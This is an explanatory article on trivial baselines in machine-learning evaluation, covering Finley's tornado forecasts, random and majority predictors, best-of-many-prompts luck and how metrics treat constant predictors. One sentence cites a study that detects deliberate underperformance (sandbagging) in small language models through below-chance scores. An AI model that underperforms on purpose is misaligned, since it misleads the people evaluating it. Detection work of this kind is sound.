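# Trivial baselines in machine-learning evaluation: random, majority, constant and keyword predictors, and where they match fine-tuned models

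## What a trivial baseline is, and why a score needs one

In machine learning, a trivial baseline is a predictor that ignores its input or uses only one crude feature of it. Examples include flipping a coin for every case, always giving the most common answer, always predicting the average of past values, and deciding by whether a text contains certain words. Researchers compare a model's score with a trivial baseline's score because the baseline shows how much of a test a program can get right without doing the task being tested.

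The idea is older than machine learning, and the case that textbooks still use to explain it comes from weather forecasting.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day until the end of May, Finley declared the conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. The results appeared in July, and more than 95% of the forecasts had come true. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed, pools them into four counts:

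| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's 28 hits and 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts made him right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone could do better, without looking at a weather map, by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That constant forecast would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, with 51 errors to Finley's 95.

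The difference comes entirely from the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado. He was right on 28 of them, and the constant forecast was right on the other 72. In the remaining cases, both forecasters got the same 2,680 quiet cases right and missed the same 23 tornadoes. Finley therefore scores higher on this measure only if more than half of his tornado forecasts come true. Murphy's breakdown by month contains one stretch where they did, the eight-hour forecasts for May, when 8 of 10 tornado forecasts came true. Finley got 550 of those 558 forecasts right, while the constant forecast would have got 544.

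In the part of his reply that Halbert (2021) reprints in *Library Series*, Gilbert found encouraging progress in Finley's work and asked readers not to think that he undervalued it. He thought the fallacy was counting forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as if they were equally difficult.

The counts bear this out. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts over the season at random would have expected about 2 hits, and Finley had 28, which is more than half of all the tornadoes observed. A teaching page by Australian weather researchers, CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, puts the odds ratio at roughly 45, meaning that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after a "tornado" forecast than after a "no tornado" one. (The page itself glosses the figure as odds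 of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. That cannot be right, since 72 of the 100 were false alarms.)

The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, who made Gilbert's point again in 1893, looked for this kind of information by checking whether different weather followed different forecasts. For Hamburg in the summer of 1883, warm weather followed 17% of the "warm" forecasts made a month ahead and 14% of the "cold" ones, so those forecasts were close to useless. For forecasts made daily, the two figures were 77% and 0%. Finley's forecasts pass Köppen's test easily but fail Gilbert's, because a percentage of correct forecasts gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed tornado. Most people living in the 18 districts would have thought a missed tornado worse. Nichols, another participant in the dispute, argued in 1890 that the more important the event, the lower the probability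 that justifies a warning. A forecaster who accepts this has good reason to issue many false alarms, and will therefore get a lower percentage correct than one who always predicts "no tornado".

So the baseline exposed the 96.6% as an empty number, and left open whether the forecasts behind it were any good.

### Labels, models and scores

In today's vocabulary, "tornado" and "no tornado" are labels, the correct answers that a predictor tries to match. A classifier picks a label from a fixed set, and a regressor predicts a number, such as a wind speed. Both usually learn from a training set of labelled examples, and researchers then score them on a test set of examples held back from training. Many classifiers in recent research are fine-tuned transformers, large neural networks such as Google's BERT that learn first from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples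 of one task (fine-tuning).

Finley's "percentage of verifications" is what machine-learning researchers call accuracy. For $M$ test cases with true labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } \hat{y}_i = y_i}{M}.$$

Two other measures, precision and recall, cover only the label of interest. Precision is the share of "tornado" predictions that come true, which for Finley is 28 out of 100. Recall is the share of actual tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, which is 28 out of 51, or 55%. The constant "no tornado" forecast has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined (0/0) because it never predicts a tornado.

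### Ignoring the input, or barely reading it

Trivial baselines fall into two groups. Input-independent baselines ignore the input. For tasks with two labels, Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, define an input-independent classifier as one whose predictions follow the same probability distribution whatever the inputs are. A coin flip meets this definition. Taken literally, so does a fixed list of answers that happens to be entirely correct. To address this, Pries and colleagues judge such a classifier on its expected score when the test cases arrive in random order.

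Researchers can run the common trivial baselines in a few lines of code with *DummyClassifier*, from the free Python machine-learning library scikit-learn. It offers five strategies, none of which uses the input, though most use the training labels. "Most_frequent", the majority baseline, always predicts the most common training label. "Prior" makes the same predictions, but its probabilities are the label frequencies in the training data, whereas "most_frequent" gives its predicted label a probability of 1. "Stratified" draws a label at random in the training proportions, and "uniform" draws one with equal chances for every label. "Constant" always predicts a label the user chooses.

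Finley's season shows how differently these behave. Suppose that the training labels had the same mix as the 2,803 forecasts, with a tornado in 1.8% of cases. The expected scores would be:

| Predictor | What it does | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most_frequent, prior | always "no tornado" | 98.2% | undefined | 0% |
| stratified | "tornado" at random, 1.8% of the time | 96.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
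| uniform | coin flip | 50% | 1.8% | 50% |
| constant, set to "tornado" | always "tornado" | 1.8% | 1.8% | 100% |
| Finley | reads weather maps | 96.6% | 28% | 55% |

Random forecasts drawn in the right proportions come within 0.2 percentage points of Finley's accuracy, and a forecaster who predicts a tornado every time has perfect recall. Only precision clearly separates Finley from these two baselines, because blind guesses at a rare event come true about as often as the event occurs, no matter how many guesses the forecaster makes. Which baseline is hard to beat depends on the metric, so a researcher who runs only one may pick an easy one.

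For regression, scikit-learn's *DummyRegressor* always predicts the training mean, the training median, another quantile of the training values, or a constant that the user sets. The documentation adds the advice "Do not use it for real problems". Its example has four training values, 2, 3, 5 and 10, so the training-mean baseline predicts 5 for everything. Regression papers often report $R^2$, defined as

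$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values in the data being scored. This metric has the baseline built in, since always predicting $\bar{y}$ gives exactly 0. On a fresh test set the mean of the training data usually lands slightly below 0, because the two means differ a little. A negative $R^2$ is therefore a quick sign that a regressor has done worse than a constant.

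The other group of trivial baselines uses only one crude feature of the input. A keyword rule marks an email as spam if it contains "free" or "winner". Another rule might use only the length of a text. It isn't always clear which predictors belong in this group. A bag-of-words classifier is crude in that it sees which words occur in a text but not their order, yet it may have thousands of weights learned from data. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "trivial predictor" as a constant or a fixed rule with no fitted parameters, and counts anything fitted as at least a simple baseline. Under that definition, the keyword rule is trivial but the bag-of-words classifier is not.

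### What goes into a score

Such predictors are useful because a test score has several sources, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Some of it may come from what the model has learned about the task. Some comes from the label distribution. If 90% of the test cases share a label, always predicting that label gives 90% accuracy. The score also depends on the choice of metric, as the tornado table shows. And some of it may come from surface cues, which are features that correlate with the label in one dataset but aren't what the task is meant to test, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in the positive examples.

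A trivial baseline uses only one or two sources of information. The majority baseline uses only the label distribution, so its score shows how well a predictor can do from that alone under the chosen metric. A keyword rule does the same for one surface cue. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026), for example, tests a method for predicting, from images of people's eating environments, how those people would answer six questions on a five-point scale. Random guessing averaged 20.5% accuracy, the majority baseline 34.0% and the proposed method 40.1%. The method's accuracy is about twice that of random guessing but only about six points above the majority baseline, and it trails that baseline on two of the six questions, by 9.3 points on one of them.

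The comparison shows that the label distribution alone can explain all but six points of the 40.1%. Those six points are not a pure measure of what the method learned from the images, because a model does not start from the majority score and add to it. The same subtraction would give Finley a "lead" of minus 1.6 points. A model can also beat the majority baseline by using a surface cue that no one has tested.

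Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, call a performance score without a baseline basically meaningless. That is a little strong for accuracy on a test with two evenly balanced labels, where most readers already know that guessing scores 50%. It is about right for imbalanced data, where papers still sometimes omit the baseline. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, examined Tabula-8B, a fine-tuned transformer that reads table rows as text and predicts a missing entry. On a stroke-prediction dataset it reached 94.9% accuracy, the same as always predicting the most common label (the majority baseline). Across 165 datasets it averaged 63.4%, against 48.7% for the majority baseline, but it showed no gain on 65 of them. Gorla and Puduppully also surveyed five papers on models of this type, and none reported a majority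 baseline.

A model can be less accurate than the majority baseline and still have learned something. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, can help show whether it has. On the stroke data, kappa is zero, so the model's predictions carried essentially no information about who had a stroke. On a dataset of Uber trips, the model's accuracy was 8.7 points below the majority baseline's, but its kappa was 0.167, so it had learned something that accuracy didn't show. The scikit-learn tutorial *Performance metrics and Model Evaluation* warns that dismissing a classifier because it ties a dummy at 90% accuracy would be "judging too quickly", since accuracy is a poor measure for imbalanced data.

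Van de Bijl and colleagues treat it as a major warning sign when a model loses to a predictor that does not use the input. Pries and colleagues add that a model should always beat such a baseline if its developers optimised it for the measure used in the comparison. This condition makes the test fair, since a forecaster like Finley, who was trying to warn people of tornadoes, had no reason to maximise the percentage of correct forecasts. A team that trains a classifier for accuracy and reports accuracy cannot explain a loss to a constant predictor in this way.

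Beating a trivial baseline proves much less than losing to one. Van de Bijl and colleagues compare a baseline to the bar in a high jump, which can't distinguish a professional from an amateur if anyone can clear it. They complain that beating a simple baseline can teach us nothing and that the choice among such baselines is arbitrary. Both are fair reasons to choose the baseline carefully and to expect little from beating it. A model that does beat it still may not have understood its input.

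### Other things to compare a model with

Most papers compare their model with something, typically the strongest earlier method. That comparison tests only whether the new method improves on what people could use before. Van de Bijl and colleagues note that the best method changes quickly and that others often cannot rerun it because they lack the code or computing power. The comparison can also mislead when the earlier method was no better than a constant predictor. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) re-examined models that predict whether people in a building would like it warmer or cooler, and found that one of the original studies had no random baseline. The replication added a majority baseline and two kinds of random guessing. It found no support for the claimed improvement, and attributed part of the problem to models that had overfitted to the majority label, some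 of which never predicted one of the classes.

Human performance shows how far the model is from what people can do on the same test. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a set of 46 criteria for judging AI benchmarks, lists the human level and the random level as separate items, and a benchmark earns full marks for the human one only if its developers explain how they measured it. The two levels are most useful together. If people score 90% on a test, a model scores 60% and guessing yields 50%, the model has covered 10 of the 40 points that separate guessing from people, even though its score is two-thirds of the human score.

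Finally, a researcher can ask whether a task needs a complicated model at all, and for that a trivial baseline is too weak an opponent. Ellington and colleagues had an AI system, Claude Opus 5, write ordinary baselines for 36 prediction tasks from papers in leading scientific journals, each of which had proposed a deep-learning method. These were real models. More than half were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and some were even neural networks. The trivial predictor had a humbler job, to mark the zero of the scale:

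$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{baseline} - \text{trivial}}{\text{deep learning} - \text{trivial}}.$$

A baseline has a strength of 0 if it does no better than the trivial predictor and 1 if it matches the published method. The automatic baseline's median strength over the 36 tasks was 0.955, and it matched or beat the published score on 12 of them. On six tasks, all with raw sequences, structure strings or atomic coordinates as input, it recovered less than half of the published method's lead over the trivial predictor.

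## Random guessing and how high luck can reach

A random guesser's score varies from run to run, unlike a constant predictor's, which is fixed for a given test set. On a small test set, the luckiest of several random guessers can score well above chance.

### One guesser

Suppose that every question has $m$ possible answers and a guesser picks one with equal chances, without reading the question. Whatever the right answer is, the guesser hits it with probability $1/m$, which is 50% for two choices and 25% for four. This holds even if nearly all the questions have the same right answer, because

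$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} P(y=\ell)\cdot\frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m}.$$

Call this probability $p$. If the guesses on $n$ questions are independent, the number of right ones, $X$, follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The accuracy $X/n$ then averages $p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

On 100 two-choice questions, random guessers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 95% of guessers score between 40% and 60%, and nearly 3% score 60% or higher. On 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, about 95% of guessers score between 47% and 53%, and fewer than one in a billion reach 60%. *CGBench* (2025), a clinical genetics benchmark, reports a random baseline of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.032 for 242 yes/no items.

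The lower tail is useful too, since a model that scores far below chance must contain some information about which answers to avoid. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a binomial test to look for such scores in small language models told to underperform, on sets of 500 questions where chance is 10%.

When the number of choices varies, the expected accuracy of random guessing is the average of $1/m$ over the questions, where $m$ is the number of choices for each question. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2026) calculate a baseline of 28% this way for the multiple-choice exam questions in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*. Two small, older models scored 31.0% and 21.9%, and they judged neither score significantly above guessing. If they had assumed four choices for every question, the baseline would have been 25%, and the 31.0% score would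 have been 6 percentage points above it instead of 3.

Stricter scoring sharply lowers the score expected from random guessing. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, has a score that counts a group of related questions only if the model gets all of them right. The chances of guessing each answer multiply, so a random guesser has a 1 in 64 chance of getting a group of three four-choice questions right.

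### Guessing by label frequency, and with several labels

The "stratified" guesser in scikit-learn guesses each label at the rate it appears in the training data. If label $\ell$ has the share $q_\ell$ in both the training and the test data, the guesser's expected accuracy is $\sum_\ell q_\ell^2$. With a 90/10 split that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, compared with 50% for uniform guessing and 90% for always guessing the majority label. Proportional guessing never has a higher expected accuracy than always choosing the most common label, because $\sum_\ell q_\ell^2$ cannot exceed the largest $q_\ell$. However, it sometimes predicts the rare labels, which matters for metrics that give each label equal weight.

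For two-label tasks, van de Bijl and colleagues generalise this to a family of guessers. Each guesser picks a fraction $\theta$ of the test cases at random and labels them positive. The baseline is the guesser with the best expected score on the chosen metric.

A single run of a random baseline can score above or below its expected value by luck. Users can fix the random seed to get the same predictions every time, as described in the scikit-learn documentation, but the score may still be lucky or unlucky. Calculating the expected score with a formula removes this luck, and where no simple formula exists, averaging many simulated runs works nearly as well. *CGBench* does this for a task with several right answers per case, drawing five codes at random 100 times for each case and averaging the results.

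When an item can carry several labels, a guesser also has to decide how many to give. *FRaN-X* (Muratov, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the people and organisations in news articles and assigns each one or more of 22 narrative roles, such as "Victim" or "Foreign Adversary". Its three baselines all draw the number of roles, $k$, from the training data, so if 90% of the training examples have one role, the guesser gives one role 90% of the time. The baselines differ in how they choose the roles. The results below are for all five languages together. Exact match is the share of cases with exactly the right set of roles, and macro-F1 averages F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, over the roles.

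| Predictor | How it chooses the $k$ roles | Macro-F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | all roles equally likely | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Top-k | the $k$ commonest in training | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Frequency-weighted | at random, common roles more likely | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| FRaN-X | reads the article | 31.2% | 44.3% |

Top-k was bound to do badly on macro-F1 because it never predicts most of the 22 roles, and each of those scores zero. Its low exact match is more surprising. Muratov and colleagues interpret poor results from this baseline as a sign that the most common roles in training were not the most common in the test articles. In English, though, it had the best exact match of the three baselines, 5.2% against 1.7% for each of the others, but differences this small may be luck. In Bulgarian, the fully random baseline scored zero on every metric, which can easily happen with only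 a few dozen cases.

How the guesser chooses $k$ can change its score a great deal. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a cybersecurity benchmark, has malware questions with nine options, and an answer is correct only if it contains all the right options and no others. A guesser that picks a random number from one to nine, then that many options at random, gets 0.63% of the questions right. One that always picks a single option gets 4.3%, because 39% of the questions have only one right option. Drawing from all 511 possible sets with equal chances would give 0.2%. All three methods could fairly be called random, so a paper with such a task needs to describe the one it uses.

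### The best of many guessers

In-context learning gives a language model a few solved examples (demonstrations) in its prompt instead of further training. The model's accuracy can change a lot with the choice and order of examples and the wording of the instructions, so researchers often try many prompts on one validation set, a set of labelled examples kept for such choices, and keep the best. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of $t$ prompts should be compared with the best of $t$ random guessers rather than a single one.

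Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ answers right. The best of $t$ independent guessers gets at most $k$ right only if all of them do, which has probability $F(k)^t$. The probability that the best gets exactly $k$ right is therefore $F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t$, and the expected accuracy of the best is

$$E[\text{best accuracy}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left(F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right).$$

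With $t=1$ this reduces to the ordinary baseline, $p$.

Take 100 two-choice questions and 10 tries. A single guesser gets at most 57 right with probability 0.933, and $0.933^{10}$ is about 0.5, so half the time the best of ten guessers gets 58 or more right. Yauney and Mimno put the expected maximum at about 0.575 (the formula gives 0.577), compared with 0.50 for one guesser. The bar rises further with more tries, and much less on a larger test set:

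| Expected accuracy, two choices | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One guesser | 50% | 50% |
| Best of 10 | 58% | 52% |
| Best of 200 | 64% | 54% |

The expected maximum is an average, so lucky guessers beat it about half the time, and a prompt that barely clears it has shown little. The tail probability is more informative. If a prompt gets $k_0$ answers right, the probability that the best of $t$ guessers does at least as well is

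$$p_{\max} = 1 - F(k_0-1)^t.$$

If a prompt gets 60 out of 100 two-choice questions right, the probability that random guessing would do at least as well is 2.8% with one try, which many researchers would call significant. The probability rises to 25% for the best of 10 tries and 99.7% for the best of 200. Readers can't tell these cases apart without the number of tries, $t$, which papers rarely report. In a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that reported the best score over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of tries.

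### How often it changed the verdict

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, OLMo, Falcon and a version of each trained to follow instructions. They compressed the models' weights to 4 bits to make the setting hard. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, cut to at most 200 questions each, and put one, two or four demonstrations in the prompt. This gave 288 combinations of model, task and number of demonstrations. For nearly all of them, they tried 200 prompts and kept the best score.

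The best prompt beat the ordinary random baseline in 255 combinations and the expected maximum in 199. The other 56, or 22% of the apparent successes, were no better than the best of equally many random guessers would be on average. Five tasks account for 51 of the 56, including judging whether an argument is valid and naming a film from emojis. Eight tasks had none, including the smallest, with 32 questions, because the models scored high enough there to beat both baselines. Without the compression, the share of apparent successes that failed to beat the expected maximum fell to 15.8%.

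The share of above-chance results that failed the stronger test fell further when Yauney and Mimno applied the formula to other researchers' published results. Where those researchers had tried only 10 prompts per task, the share was 3.3% on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another. The 22% figure therefore applies to weak models, small test sets and searches over many prompts.

They also checked whether the stronger baseline helps predict performance on new questions. They split each task at random into a validation set (75%) and a test set (25%), picked the best of 200 prompts on the validation set, and checked whether it beat chance on the test set. Over 100 splits per task, it did 73% of the time. This rose to 81% when the prompt's validation score was above the ordinary baseline, and to 92% when it was above the stronger one, the expected maximum.

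The stronger rule, based on the expected maximum, caught 79% of the prompts that really beat chance, against 98% for the ordinary rule, and was right slightly less often overall (79% against 82%). It had a higher AUROC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one (0.80 against 0.67). But when both baselines are used as full probability distributions, they rank the scores identically and both reach 0.90. The expected maximum adds a stricter cut-off, which suits a researcher who wants to avoid wasting a test set on a lucky prompt.

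### The same luck in recent evaluations

Current models score far above chance on most tasks, and their developers more often ask whether a new prompt beats the old one. Picking the prompt with the best score inflates that comparison through luck in the same way. *SPLICE* (2026), a method that searches for better prompts, raised the validation score on a sentiment task from 54.0% to 59.9%. On test data, the two prompts scored 56.2% and 56.3%.

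Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how this depends on the size of the set. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

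Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated how large a gain luck alone would produce. They took the score difference between the new and old prompts on each question and shifted the differences to average zero. Then, 20,000 times, they flipped the signs at random and kept the best of $k$ simulated candidates. Two automatic prompt optimisers had each shown a gain of 6.0 points on mathematics problems. The first had checked 20 candidates on 50 problems, where luck alone gives a median gain of 6.2 points, and its gain fell to 0.4 points on test data. The second had checked 3 candidates on 100 problems, where luck alone gives more than 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and its gain on test data was 4.4 points.

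Even a large gain in the selection score does not guarantee a gain on held-out questions. With another model, the first optimiser raised its selection score on a question-answering task by 15.6 points, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as a diagnostic, not as a threshold for accepting a prompt.

Luck can also inflate the top scores on public leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 models had scores. They estimate that luck inflated the leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. That is slightly more than 0.8 points, the median improvement by which a new model took the lead in 2025.

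### What the formula leaves out

The formula for the expected maximum assumes that the $t$ guessers are independent. Two prompts for the same model usually share many answers, so 200 prompts may amount to far fewer than 200 independent tries, or to only one if they all produce the same answers. With such overlap, the formula gives too high a threshold, and a researcher may dismiss a model that has learned something.

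One way around this is to rerun the entire search on shuffled labels. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used 45 pairs of sentences to find the layer of a small language model whose internal activity best separates true from false sentences. Because neighbouring layers are far from independent, Vicidomini randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs, searched all the layers again and recorded the best AUROC, repeating this 200 times. The best AUROC averaged 0.588 on shuffled labels, compared with an expected 0.5 for a single guess and 0.938 on the real labels. The shuffled search has the same dependence between layers as the real one, so there is no need to estimate an effective number of tries.

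The formula also applies only to accuracy, and only to the best score on the set used to choose the prompt. If the researcher then runs the chosen prompt once on a held-out test set, the ordinary baseline is the right one, because only one prompt has been tried on that set. This no longer holds when researchers reuse the test set, and Yauney and Mimno note that different studies reuse a popular benchmark even if each team runs it only once.

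The calculation starts from $1/m$, so it doesn't account for how common each label is. If the answer to 70% of 1,000 yes/no questions is "yes", the best of 200 random guessers scores about 54% on average, while a prompt that leads the model to answer "yes" every time scores 70%.

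## Always predicting the same label

The constant "no tornado" forecast was more accurate than Finley's forecasts but had a recall of zero. Every constant prediction does well on some metrics and badly on others, and anyone who knows how common each label is can calculate its scores in advance.

Take a test of 1,000 posts, of which 100 are toxic. A filter that labels every post "not toxic" is right 900 times, so its accuracy is 0.90. It catches no toxic posts, and its F1 for the toxic class is 0. Written with counts instead of precision and recall, F1 is

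$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of toxic posts that the filter flags, $FP$ the number of harmless posts that it flags and $FN$ the number of toxic posts that it misses. This form gives 0 even though the filter's precision is undefined.

The table compares that filter with one that flags every post and one that flags 100 posts at random. Weighted F1, unlike macro-F1, averages the two classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size.

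| Metric | Always "not toxic" | Always "toxic" | 100 random posts flagged (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| F1, toxic class | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| F1, non-toxic class | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always predicting "not toxic" gives four different F1 scores, from 0 to 0.95, for the same 1,000 predictions, depending on how F1 is calculated. Readers can therefore learn very little from a reported F1 of 0.85 unless the paper specifies which kind it used.

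The F1 of a constant depends only on how common the predicted class is. If the class makes up a share $p$ of the test set, always predicting it gives a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

If a share $p$ of the test examples is positive, always predicting the positive label gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. This is 0.18 at $p = 0.1$, 0.67 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.95 at $p = 0.9$. A model with an F1 of 0.6 on a balanced two-label test has therefore done worse than a constant predictor, though many readers assume that 0.5 is chance for F1 as it is for accuracy.

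With $K$ classes, the constant scores zero on all but one of them, so its macro-F1 is $2p/(1+p)$ divided by $K$.

### Metrics that give a constant a fixed score

Some metrics give every uninformed predictor the same expected score, whatever the label frequencies. Balanced accuracy does this by averaging the recall of each class. A predictor that always outputs the same label has a recall of 1 on that class and 0 on the others, so its balanced accuracy is $1/K$ for $K$ classes, or 0.5 for two.

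Cohen's kappa compares the observed accuracy, $P_o$, with the accuracy $P_e$ expected from someone who hands out the same number of each label at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

For "always not toxic" both are 0.90, so kappa is 0. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between predictions and labels when both are coded as 0 and 1:

$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

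with $TN$ for the harmless posts that the filter leaves alone. Its expected value is 0 for random labelling. For a constant it is 0/0, which software usually reports as 0.

Cohen's kappa, Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy remove the reward for always guessing the common label, but each combines false positives and false negatives into one number. Suppose two filters are tested on 1,000 posts, 100 of them toxic. The first flags 50 of the toxic posts and no harmless ones. The second flags 90 toxic posts and 72 harmless ones. Both have a kappa of 0.64, and their Matthews correlations are nearly equal, at 0.69 and 0.67. Yet a site that deletes flagged posts automatically might prefer the first filter, while a site with human moderators might prefer the second. Balanced accuracy is higher for the second filter, at 0.91 against 0.75, but that score is the same for both sites.

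Balanced accuracy also doesn't reflect how rare the positive class is. A filter that gets 90% of each class right has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on any mix of posts. If 10% of posts are toxic, half of the posts it flags are toxic, but if 1% of posts are toxic, only about 8% of the flagged posts are. Kappa does change with the mix, falling from 0.80 on balanced data to 0.59 at 10% toxic and 0.14 at 1%, so kappas from datasets with different mixes are hard to compare.

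AUROC applies to models that give each post a score. A tie between a toxic post and a non-toxic one counts half, so a model that gives every post the same score gets 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. A model that scores every toxic post 0.4 and every other post 0.1 has a perfect AUROC of 1, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it labels every post "not toxic".

Something similar may have happened in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned the transformer ModernBERT on 400 synthetic examples to mark hallucinations, or false or unsupported passages in a language model's answer. The overlap between its marked passages and the annotators' was only 0.032, where 1 is perfect. But the model's probabilities correlated with the annotators' at 0.422, so the probabilities seem to have held information that was missing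 from the marked passages.

A model with a high AUROC can also produce a poor shortlist. Suppose a model ranks 90 harmless posts first, then all 100 toxic ones, then the other 810 harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.90, but a moderator who starts at the top reads 90 harmless posts before reaching a toxic one. Average precision reflects this problem. It averages the precision at each toxic post's position in the ranking, which gives 0.33 here.

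The baseline for average precision depends on $p$, the share of toxic posts in the test set. In a random ranking, the expected share of toxic posts is $p$ however far down the list the moderator reads, so the average precision is about $p$. If all posts have the same score, the only possible shortlist is the whole test set, and its precision is exactly $p$. An average precision of 0.33 is more than three times the baseline when 10% of posts are toxic, but well below it when half are.

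### The Dutch Draw

The best trivial baseline depends on the metric, since "always not toxic" scores best on accuracy and "always toxic" on toxic-class F1. Van de Bijl and colleagues choose the baseline with the Dutch Draw, which searches their family of random guessers for the one with the best expected score. Each guesser labels a share $\theta$ of the cases positive, so always predicting "not toxic" corresponds to $\theta = 0$ and always predicting "toxic" to $\theta = 1$.

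The search rarely needs a computer. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the only thing left to chance is how many of the drawn cases are really positive, and on average that is a share $\theta$ of all the positives. The expected accuracy is therefore

$$\theta p + (1-\theta)(1-p),$$

a straight line in $\theta$, so the best value lies at one end: always predict the commoner label. For F1 the expected score is

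$$\frac{2p\theta}{p+\theta},$$

which rises with $\theta$ all the way to 1, so the best choice is always to predict "positive". That brings back $2p/(1+p)$. For balanced accuracy and kappa every $\theta$ does equally well, and for precision every $\theta$ above 0 does.

One exception is the geometric mean of the two classes' recalls, which is zero for any constant predictor because its recall on one class is zero. For a test set with 9 positives and 1 negative, van de Bijl and colleagues found that the best random baseline on this metric labels 3 of the 10 cases positive.

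Macro-F1 is a more common metric than that one, and it is an exception too. Adding the corresponding term for the negative class and halving the sum gives

$$\frac{p\theta}{p+\theta} + \frac{(1-p)(1-\theta)}{(1-p)+(1-\theta)},$$

which peaks at $\theta = p$ with a value of exactly 0.5. This is why flagging 100 random posts beat "always not toxic" in the table, by 0.50 to 0.47. With $K$ classes, handing out labels at random in the test set's proportions has an expected macro-F1 of $1/K$, and a constant always gets less. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), which evaluates a transformer for protein sequences, reports a majority baseline in accuracy and macro-F1 and describes it as a lower bound for meaningful performance. For accuracy that is reasonable. For macro-F1 the bound is too low, since random labels can beat it.

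Pries and colleagues proved in 2023 that no classifier that ignores its input has a better expected score than the best Dutch Draw. The result holds when there are two labels, the metric doesn't depend on the order of the test cases, the test set is in random order, and any undefined score counts as the worst possible value. In a randomly ordered test set, all lists of predictions with the same number of positives have the same expected score, so a classifier that ignores its input can influence its expected score only through the number of positives it predicts. If that number varies from run to run, the classifier's expected score is an average of the expected scores for each number, which can't exceed the best of them.

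Pries and colleagues discuss two advantages the Dutch Draw has over an ordinary classifier. It labels the whole test set at once, so it can predict an exact number of positives. For accuracy, it also relies on information about which label is more common in the test set, which researchers can usually estimate from the training data. They left open whether a similar result holds for more than two labels.

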